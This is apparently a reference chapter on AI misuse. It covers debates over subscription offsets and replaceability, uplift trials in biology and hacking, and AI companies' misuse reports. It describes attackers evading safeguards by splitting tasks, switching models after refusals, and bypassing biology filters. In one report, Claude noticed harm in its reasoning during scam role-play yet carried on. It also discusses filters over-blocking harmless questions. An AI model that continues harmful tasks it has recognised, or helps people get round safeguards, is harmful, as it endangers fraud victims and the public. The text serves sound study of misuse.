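Users of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, debated these links. In *Donation offsets for ChatGPT Plus subscriptions*, Ladish (2023) announced that he would spend $480 on ChatGPT over two years and give $240 each to two organisations that work on AI risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worried that companies were building powerful models recklessly and might cause a catastrophe, a different danger from misuse. He admitted that $20 a month was little to a company that spent hundreds of millions on training, but wanted to acknowledge that he was contributing.

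A commenter called TheoC argued that donating a dollar to a charity would not offset giving a dollar to OpenAI, because safety research was shorter of talent and ideas than of money. TheoC added that even free users supply training data and encourage investment, and that people who abstain can establish a norm that spreads to many others. Neel Nanda replied that one subscription had a negligible effect among so many users, and that worrying about it caused more stress than it was worth. When TheoC objected that the same could be said of flying or eating meat, Nanda agreed and said he held the same view about those. He also doubted that the average abstainer would win over more than about five people who would not have changed anyway.

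Nanda makes the more convincing argument about money, and the case is even stronger for misuse. The three links differ a good deal when the concern is other people's crimes.

Subscription revenue can increase or reduce misuse. It pays for more capable models, which may help criminals, but also for the staff who look for criminals. If customers who care about misuse leave, those who don't will make up a larger share of the company's customers, including the people who told Anthropic that its model refuses too much. Switching from a careless supplier to a careful one avoids this problem, because the business the careless supplier loses goes to the careful one.

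Of the ways that ordinary use might contribute to misuse, supplying training data has the weakest connection to it. It is hard to see how one teacher's lesson plans would make a model better at fraud in particular, and one person's chats improve a model in general far too little to notice. Some services also let users keep their conversations out of training, so those who object to contributing data can opt out and still use the product.

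The argument that restraint sets an example is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't depend on affecting a company's finances. A school that tells its pupils why it won't buy from a supplier whose image tool undresses people may change what the pupils think is acceptable. Abstaining silently wouldn't set that example. Ladish similarly defended offsets as a costly public signal that others could coordinate around, though another commenter warned him that some people would conclude he had lost focus.

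Offsetting also makes much less sense outside emissions. A driver can at least try to pay to remove each tonne of carbon the car emits. A chatbot user has no comparable unit of harm, and Ladish acknowledged that he had no principled reason for matching his subscription dollar for dollar with donations. Someone who wants to reduce fraud would do better to look for the donation that prevents the most fraud than to match the price of a subscription.

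### "If we do not, someone else will"

Developers' excuse for not holding back is that somebody else would take their place. According to this replaceability argument, if one company declines to release a model or refuses a Pentagon contract, a rival will step in, so the victims will be no better off and the company will have given up the income for nothing. Developers can't use the inefficacy argument, which holds that a single customer's act is too small to matter, because a single company's act is important.

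In a famous 1973 example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He hates the work, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who will pursue it with much more zeal. Judged only by the results, George should accept. Williams thought that a morality based only on results left out George's integrity.

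Even judged by results alone, the argument that someone else will do what one party refuses to do holds completely only if the replacement is immediate, equally good and equally cheap, and if the refusal influences nobody. None of these conditions is guaranteed.

Delay is the easiest effect of restraint to quantify. At the rate Commey assumes, half of sophisticated adversaries would have a substitute for a withheld model after about nine months. Withholding the model would then delay the typical attacker in this group by about nine months, during which software companies can fix flaws and legislators can pass a law. The argument that "someone else will" do it anyway is nearly always a prediction, and it omits how long that will take.

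Price matters most for casual misuse. Suppose a free app stops making fake nudes, and the only alternative costs $50 and takes an hour to set up. A determined abuser will pay, but a 14-year-old who wanted to humiliate a classmate that afternoon may not. The alternative therefore replaces only part of the harm the free app was enabling.

The effect on norms is the least certain of the three. The first company to sell a dangerous product makes it easier for others to say that everybody does it, and a company that refuses can make refusal look normal. Competition may outweigh this effect, since a refusal changes little if rivals treat it as an opportunity. Buddeberg compares military AI with the nuclear arms race, in which the possibility that one side will use a weapon seems to force the others to acquire it, if only for defence.

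The excuse can also be self-fulfilling. If five companies each release a model because they expect the other four to, each is right about the others, and none makes a difference alone. But if all five had held back, nobody could have got the model from any of them. The situation is the same as in Sinnott-Armstrong's airport example, except that five companies can talk to each other, or a government can regulate them, much more easily than anyone can organise the passengers in a departure lounge.

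Companies sometimes add that it is better for them to do the work than for someone less careful to do it. This may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that refusal makes no difference. If a careful supplier leads to less misuse than a careless one, then suppliers are not interchangeable, and each one's safeguards matter. A company that uses this defence has to show that it is more careful by doing things its rival wouldn't have done.

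Being replaceable doesn't remove a developer's part in the harm, though it may affect the blame. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* describes how the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin distinguish joining in a wrong from contributing to it. A researcher who improves a face-recognition algorithm that police later use against dissidents has contributed to the wrong without joining in it. Whether she deserves blame presumably depends on what she could have foreseen and what she could have done instead.

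### The unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg treat the fact that many others could take the same step as a reason for caution, though it can seem to excuse a developer who releases something others could also release. They consider a group of well-meaning people, any of whom can take an irreversible step alone. One of their examples is a team of scientists who have accidentally made an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

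The trouble is that each member's judgement contains some error, and the member who errs furthest on the side of optimism decides for everyone. Suppose that releasing a certain model would do more harm than good, that *n* developers could release it, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that none of them releases it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one does is

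1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each developer's chance of error, *p*, is 5%, the risk is 5% with one developer, about 40% with ten (1 − 0.95^10), and about 64% with twenty. To reduce the risk with ten developers to 5%, each would have to cut its chance of error to about 0.5%. Each developer therefore needs to be more careful than it would if it were the only one.

Real developers' mistakes are not independent, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If they all made the same mistakes, the risk would stay at 5% however many developers there were, so the true figure probably lies between 5% and 40%. The formula also treats one release as enough to do the damage. That is reasonable for open weights, which nobody can recall, but a company that wrongly offers a hosted model can withdraw it.

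The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which a member of such a group gives some weight to what the others think before acting alone. For example, the members might discuss the matter and vote. If ten developers each had a 5% chance of being wrong and decided by majority, at least six would have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance of that would be about 3 in a million.

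A rule that requires everyone to agree would be less attractive because it would give each developer a veto. If each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a *useful* release, the same formula gives a 40% chance that somebody would block it. Conformity is also sometimes a mistake, because the majority can be wrong and the lone dissenter right. The curse is a good argument for consulting others before an irreversible release, but not for being cautious about everything.

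When several of a developer's competitors could have released a similar model and have chosen not to, "someone else will" is a poor prediction, and their restraint is some evidence that they have seen a danger the developer has missed. Once one of them has released such a model, the developer would no longer be acting unilaterally by releasing its own, and what its release would add depends on how much its model improves on the first.

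### Whether a model can be safe on its own

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that a developer can't prevent misuse mainly by changing the model, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context that the model lacks. In their example, a marketing department and a phishing gang may ask for much the same persuasive email. The model has no information about who will receive the email or where its link will lead, so it must either help both or refuse both. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the main defences belong elsewhere, for instance in the email provider's filters, which can examine the link and the sender.

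The argument explains much of why refusal training disappoints people. A model that refused everything a criminal might want would be nearly useless, since criminals, like everyone else, want letters, translations and working code. A patient attacker can also split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and give them to different models.

A model can refuse some requests without knowing who is asking, because hardly anybody has a good reason to make them. Examples include requests for a sexual image of a real 13-year-old or for complete instructions for spreading a deadly virus. Such requests account for a small share of misuse for fraud but a large share of misuse for sexual images of children.

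A developer also has access to information that its model lacks. The model may receive a request for one polite email about an unpaid invoice, while the company that hosts it can see that the same account has requested 4,000 of them that morning, each in the name of a different bank. The company can also compare new accounts with those it has already banned. If safety is a property of the whole system around a model, then the company that runs most of that system has more responsibility, and it can't meet that responsibility just by training the model to refuse.

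An imperfect barrier can still be worth having. Email filters, for example, stop only some phishing, but people keep using them.

The second reply, however, works only for hosted models. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies almost in full to open-weight models, where the only remaining defences are those the developer managed to build into the weights and those that stand between the attacker and the victim.

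## Experiments on how much AI helps unskilled people cause harm

Safeguards against misuse achieve little if the model would not help attackers anyway. Researchers have often judged a model's danger by comparing its scores on biology or hacking questions with those of experts. But these scores don't measure what a person can do with the model's answers, which is what an attack depends on. In 2025 and 2026, several groups ran larger experiments with people to measure this.

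### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial resembles a drug trial. Researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task and the same amount of time. One group can use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The researchers decide in advance what will count as success, then compare the share of each group that succeeded.

The researchers decide who uses AI because people who choose to use it may be more motivated or better with computers than people who don't. The internet-only group shows what people could have done without AI, which matters because so much technical instruction is already online. Choosing the measure in advance stops researchers from reporting whichever of dozens of results is most striking.

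Researchers often report the result as a ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 10% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference. Because luck also affects who succeeds, researchers give a 95% interval around the ratio, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data. If that range includes 1, they call the result "not statistically significant". AI may still have had an effect, since the same range may also include 2, a doubling of the success rate.

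Few AI companies had run such trials by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven companies, Anthropic, which had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Trials with groups that small can reliably detect only very large effects.

Some trials also stay secret. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies in biology, cybersecurity and other fields. The interviews covered 16 studies, with a median of 110 participants. The interviewees did not expect to publish three of these studies, for commercial or security reasons.

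### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which took place near Boston in summer 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself.

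An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if safeguards failed completely. Active Site blocked AI on the internet-only group's laptops and network. Neither group received any laboratory training beyond safety, and the scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

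The main measure was whether a person finished all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the separate tasks:

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
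| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The main result is very imprecise. The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit both a large drop in success and a more than twofold rise. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have done better than the group without AI. Active Site planned the trial assuming that about 19% would finish without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer did, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

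The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the measure they fixed beforehand. Still, it suggests that AI probably helped a little and probably did not triple the chance of success.

The AI group also got further through the tasks, even where it didn't finish more of them. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. This partial progress matters because an attacker has no eight-week deadline, and someone who is close to finishing after eight weeks might finish later.

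The result surprised most people who had tried to predict it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with a record of accurate forecasts, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

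After the forecasters learned the result, their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both surveys, 30 left their estimate unchanged. Such a small change seems sensible after one imprecise trial of beginners, especially as the question also covered accidents.

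### Biology at a computer

AI helped beginners much more with tasks that required no physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Researchers gave 57 biology novices difficult questions and design problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, each worked either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

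With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or to roughly three and a half times its original level. The headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, compares odds, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The effect is large, and the interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, is well above 1.

The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, though the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. AI made no clear difference on one long virology problem, where everyone had received the key paper. Much of AI's help may therefore be in finding the right source.

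The models often did better alone than with a novice. On one molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 25%, while models alone scored 49%. The novices were evidently overruling good answers or asking poor questions, so this kind of experiment can underestimate what the same model would do with a better user or with no user.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has a similar finding on planning. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, or set of step-by-step instructions, for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of people could write a feasible protocol without AI, about 34% could do so with it. A person who has written a protocol still has to carry it out.

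Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards. In the body of the paper, they report the weaker finding that 89.6% gave "no indication of difficulty" in what they wrote. That figure would include anyone who didn't mention safeguards, even if they never encountered any. Participants were also working through exam questions, which a model has less reason to refuse than an open request for a weapon. And they could use several companies' models, so if one refused, they could try another.

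The safeguards have changed since then, too. Experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed 10 minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get past those of a model released six months later. Most novices would give up long before seven hours.

In 2026 Anthropic went further and had its Claude Fable 5 model pass many biology questions to a less capable one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut these switches by about 85%, because too many harmless questions were triggering them. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model, Opus 5. But Opus 5 is newer than any model Zhang and colleagues tested, so it may still give more help than their participants had.

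### Why knowledge tests and laboratory work disagree

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that AI models have come close to perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biology and clearly beat human experts. Yet models with scores like these barely helped beginners finish the work in Boston. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work.

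One explanation is that experts write the test questions. They know which details matter and use the right terms, while a beginner may ask a vague question and miss a wrong answer. Active Site's participants also didn't use all of the models' features. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of the experiment might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense for skills that people learn by watching. The AI group became less confident in the models between the second week and the eighth, while the people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

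More practice with AI might have improved the results, but the evidence conflicts. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. But the UK AI Security Institute mentions internal studies in which novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and those who used it more did better. It is unclear whether using AI more led to better results in these studies, since people whose experiments are going well may stay longer and ask more questions.

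The other explanation is "tacit knowledge", skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can't give a beginner that kind of manual skill. If this were the main obstacle, better models would make little difference. Many people took the Boston result as evidence for this reassuring view.

A later analysis of the same data weakens that conclusion. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, where the AI group had done slightly worse. Participants had to choose the right materials and method before doing anything by hand, and they could make those choices entirely at a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, only 29 used a combination that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41%) completed the task.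 Active Site had recorded 56 of the 60 as choosing correctly, but many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Comparing the 12 successes with those 56 made most of the failures look like problems with manual skill.

So about half of these participants failed at least in part because of a choice that a good adviser could have corrected, and the models had often given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but we can't tell from it how much more. The 29 who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory, so the other 31 might not have reached 41% even with perfect advice.

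Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn than the phrase "tacit knowledge" suggests. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak of SecureBio, separates routine skills, which beginners can learn in days or weeks, from expert judgement about unfamiliar failures, which can take years. It argues that governments shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The Boston data support the claim about routine skills, since 55% of people with no AI and no teacher learned to grow human cells, far more than Active Site had expected. But only 12% of that group produced the virus, so the harder skills did hold most people back.

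### Two studies of hacking

A person can carry out an entire cyberattack at a keyboard, with no physical barrier to overcome. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the research institute RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. About half of the 157 participants could use AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest could not. The participants, some of them novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps that a real intruder might take.

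AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants, but the study's estimates for completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant. On the harder attacks, almost everybody failed with or without AI. Completion rates are a poor measure of whether AI helps in such cases, because a person who gets 60% of the way instead of 10% still counts as a failure.

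The novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI taught them some basics and perhaps encouraged them to keep going. Safeguards slowed people down. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half needed at least three follow-ups. Unlike Active Site, RAND tested models with some of their safeguards in place.

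RAND published this fairly reassuring result on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an agent from Anthropic that can run programs and carry out long tasks on its own. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, it solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck. Human participants had spent up to eight hours on the harder challenges, with the help of chatbots from August 2025, and nearly all of them had failed.

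The second study had no novices and no control group, so it isn't an uplift trial. The missing control group matters less than it would in most studies, because the first study had already shown that people without AI could hardly ever complete the harder attacks. The lack of novices is a bigger weakness, because even if the agent can complete an attack, a novice would still have to install it, keep it from refusing and choose a target. Sperisen and colleagues think installation is becoming less of an obstacle, partly because a chatbot can explain how to do it.

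The challenges were also easier than many real targets. They involved vulnerable systems with nobody defending them. A company's security staff might notice an intruder and shut them out, and they can use AI too. In at least one case, an agent saved time by building on a different model's earlier progress in the same system. These limits make it uncertain how often a novice with an agent would succeed against a well-defended company. They offer less reassurance to the owner of an old, unpatched server. AI companies have also already recorded real intrusions in which AI did much of the work.

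The two studies differed mainly in the kind of help the AI gave. A chatbot tells a person what to do next, and the person can misunderstand, lose patience or type the wrong command, whereas an agent does the next step itself. The progress from the chatbots of August 2025 to the agents of April 2026 took about eight months. RAND published the first study after that, so anyone who read only that study in June 2026 would have come away with a conclusion that was no longer true.

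Biology may not change as suddenly as hacking, since an agent still needs a person or machine to handle the cells. But the part of the Boston trial that people could do at a computer is the kind of work at which agents have improved most. Better agents make developers' safeguards against hacking more valuable than they were in 2025, because blocking a novice now removes far more of that person's ability to do harm. They also make substitution a bigger problem, since a blocked novice needs only one unprotected agent to regain that ability.

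### Whether volunteers resemble attackers

Beginners may be the wrong people to test. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995, had trained scientists among its members. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Many people have this training. Jia and colleagues cite an official estimate that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

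If AI does help partly trained people first, a trial of novices will reveal the danger late. By the time a beginner can finish the whole sequence with AI, a disaffected biology graduate may have been able to do so for a year. But far more people lack biology training than have it, so even a small uplift for novices could add many potential attackers. In RAND's first study, novices also seemed to gain more than technical participants did at hacking. AI may help experts most with some tasks and beginners most with others, and nobody has yet run a public trial large enough to establish whom it helps most with laboratory work.

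Volunteers also differ from attackers in motivation and circumstances. Active Site paid participants by the hour, with a bonus for staying to the end, and 25 of the 153 still dropped out or missed too many sessions. A person planning a massacre might work nights for a year. An attacker could also email an expert, ask a question on a forum or study at home, none of which participants could do. These differences suggest the trial underestimates the danger.

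Other differences suggest the opposite. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, while an attacker would have to obtain them without arousing suspicion. Participants did each task separately and never had to combine them into one working project, and their virus was simpler to make than influenza. It isn't obvious which set of differences matters more.

A trial can also test only one route to a harmful result. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed warned that finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule it out on others. A person who can't make a virus might still use AI to choose an easier weapon, and a trial about viruses would miss this.

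### Keeping up with new models

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, helped Active Site run its trial and later drew some lessons from it. The most basic is that trials are slower than product launches. Four new leading models came out during the trial, and companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Participants got access to some of the new models partway through, so the AI group was using different tools in August than in June.

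Developers can also update a model without changing its name. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start refusing more requests after an update, which could make it impossible to compare the two halves of a study. Another pointed out that users change too, and that someone who gets nothing from AI today might do much better after six months of learning to use it. Researchers can repeat an exam on a new model with little effort, but they have to recruit new people to repeat a trial.

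METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can apply to each model. Finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Setting up the Boston trial took a team of four more than a year, but the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million METR cites for one well-known set of biology questions. Trials with teams of experts would be harder still, because there are fewer experts to recruit and no agreed way to score research that nobody has done before.

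This schedule works only if a developer can correct a mistake. Suppose a trial in March shows that a hosted model released in January gives dangerous help. The company can tighten the model's safeguards, though the public will have faced a higher risk for two months. Developers of open-weight models can't do this once a model is released, so they have more reason to run the trial first, even though it would delay the release.

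METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial proves they are needed. Filters take months to develop, and early versions annoy legitimate users by blocking too much, as the changes to Fable 5 show. RAND's experience with hacking supports this advice. A company that had waited for a significant result from human volunteers would have started selling its agents before it began work on the filters.

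The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only slow change in biology. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would finish if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Those forecasts now look low, but they were made before RAND's follow-up and the reanalysis of the Boston transcripts. The forecasters said they would raise their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak to 0.7% if a new trial found that 25% of people could finish with AI and only 5% without it.

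Even a perfect trial could not show how many people want to do harm, since researchers ask and pay the participants to attempt the task. If AI raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, 1,000 would-be attackers would carry out 50 more successful attacks, but ten would carry out only 0.5 more on average. The forecasters had to guess the number of would-be attackers, which may be one reason they disagreed so much. Before they saw the result, the middle half of their estimates of the probability of a major outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

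## What AI companies' own records show about misuse

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish reports on the misuse they catch. These reports cover real attempts, whereas volunteers in an uplift trial only act out an attack. They are the best evidence of what criminals and governments do with AI, but poor evidence of how often it happens, because each company sees only its own customers and chooses which cases to publish.

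### How a company catches misuse

Most detection starts automatically. Programs called classifiers screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, such as weapons development, and can block them immediately. Other programs look for suspicious accounts, such as groups of new accounts that hide their location behind the same proxy service. Anthropic sometimes makes the holders of such accounts prove their identity.

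Investigators then study what these systems flag. They search for other accounts the same people control and check for effects outside the platform, such as propaganda written with the model appearing on social media. If they confirm the misuse, the company bans the accounts and adjusts its classifiers to recognise similar activity. It may also tell the authorities, the victims or other AI companies. Some investigations begin with an outside tip. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fake grassroots campaign in Kenya, which Anthropic found after OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

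Some misuse gets past AI companies' safeguards, and nobody knows how much. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the project into small, innocent-looking tasks. Some business services keep no record of conversations, and one reseller used such a service to hide what its customers were doing. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, either because their stronger safeguards worked or because the attackers hid better.

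The reports don't give a rate of misuse per user either. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company disrupted and reported between February 2024 and October 2025. This count can't be converted into a meaningful rate per user, because one network may be a single person and another a scam centre with many staff, and because it leaves out everyone OpenAI missed or didn't report.

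OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them. This comparison makes the company look good, and it can include only the scams that OpenAI recognised. It also counts uses rather than victims, so checking a suspicious text message, which protects one household, counts as much as writing a scam message that can be sent to thousands of people.

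### Cases from Anthropic's 2026 report

Anthropic's report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and "distillation", in which a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers without permission. Distillation mainly harms Anthropic's business, so most of it falls outside this reference's definition of misuse. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it found and "aren't typical misuse".

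In Mali, one customer used Claude in place of a team of engineers to build a national surveillance system. Anthropic thinks the customer was an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, who worked with the state intelligence service. The system, called Lakana 360, monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and it can recognise people by voice after they change SIM cards. It also writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the court-order check removed from the part of the system that writes the dossiers. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures.

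Anthropic banned the consultant, but this didn't stop the surveillance. The intelligence service runs the system and its AI models on local computers, so it no longer needs Claude. A company can therefore record a successful ban while the harm continues. To prevent it, Anthropic would have had to notice the project while Claude was still writing the software.

In another case, criminals used Claude in a series of break-ins. They were linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding money not to publish it. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. One of the criminals had AI agents do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking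 data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These were real companies, unlike the undefended systems in RAND's simulated attacks, so the case shows that AI agents can help people break into live businesses. It doesn't show how much the agents helped, because ShinyHunters was already carrying out large thefts without them and there is no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic's evidence is strongest on speed, with one theft taking only hours from first access to the bulk copying of data.

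Fraud can be even harder to recognise from a single conversation. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps and filled them with invented people, whose messages Claude wrote. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep chatting. The studio also used real people, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make video calls and reassure suspicious users.

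Each chat looked like ordinary role-play, so Claude almost always stayed in character. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often lacks the context to tell whether its output will do harm. Anthropic could find that context by looking at the whole network of accounts. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, however, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user mentioned a serious illness, but carried on. The 25,000 people all talked to a persona, but some may have spent nothing.

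Counting articles or posts can also exaggerate the harm of propaganda. A French advertising agency used Claude to help publish at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites, but Anthropic found little sign that real people read most of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a batch of posts that a Russian network generated from a single prompt. One post, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views on X, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. The size of the audience probably depended much more on the account than on the AI.

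### Whether attackers are becoming more dangerous

Anthropic has also tried to measure a trend, which individual cases can't establish. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The share that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

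The score adds three things: how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much damage they did or could have done. Because the score is a sum, someone who builds working malware can score highly without any known victim. Guru and colleagues chose this method so that investigators would notice such people early, and they say that the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. So the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't mean that successful attacks increased by 70%.

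Anthropic banned more than 832 accounts for hacking in that year, but the study includes only those with enough detail to classify what the person had done. A change in which accounts had enough detail could also produce the same trend. Suppose Anthropic banned 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk hackers in each half of the year. If the study included all of them in the first half, the higher-risk share would be 33%. If it included all 100 higher-risk hackers but only 80 of the low-risk ones in the second half, the share would be 56%, although the attackers hadn't changed.

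Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They also point to a change in what people asked for, which doesn't depend on the score. In the second half of the year, requests for help with building malware and phishing became less common, while requests for help with things attackers do after breaking in, such as finding accounts inside a network and extracting data automatically, became more common. But the changes were modest, and over the whole year only 54 of the 832 accounts (6.5%) used Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network, compared with 560 that used it to develop malware. The most reasonable conclusion is that attackers did start using AI for more dangerous work, but that the headline figures probably overstate the shift.

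Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation). This fits RAND's finding that an agent can do much of what a novice can't. The weak correlation may also reflect who gets caught, since the most skilled attackers are probably the best at avoiding detection.

### What a ban by one company achieves

A ban works best against someone who depends on a single model, and many of the people in these reports don't. OpenAI found in 2025 that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to methods they already used, such as fake websites, advertisements and social media accounts. They were also increasingly combining several models. For instance, a Russian influence operation that OpenAI calls "Stop News" used ChatGPT to write prompts that it apparently fed into another company's video generator. The operation had come back after OpenAI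 disrupted it a year earlier.

OpenAI's 2026 report gives an unusually clear example of a user turning to other tools after a refusal. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user also described running Chinese open-weight models locally for this kind of work.

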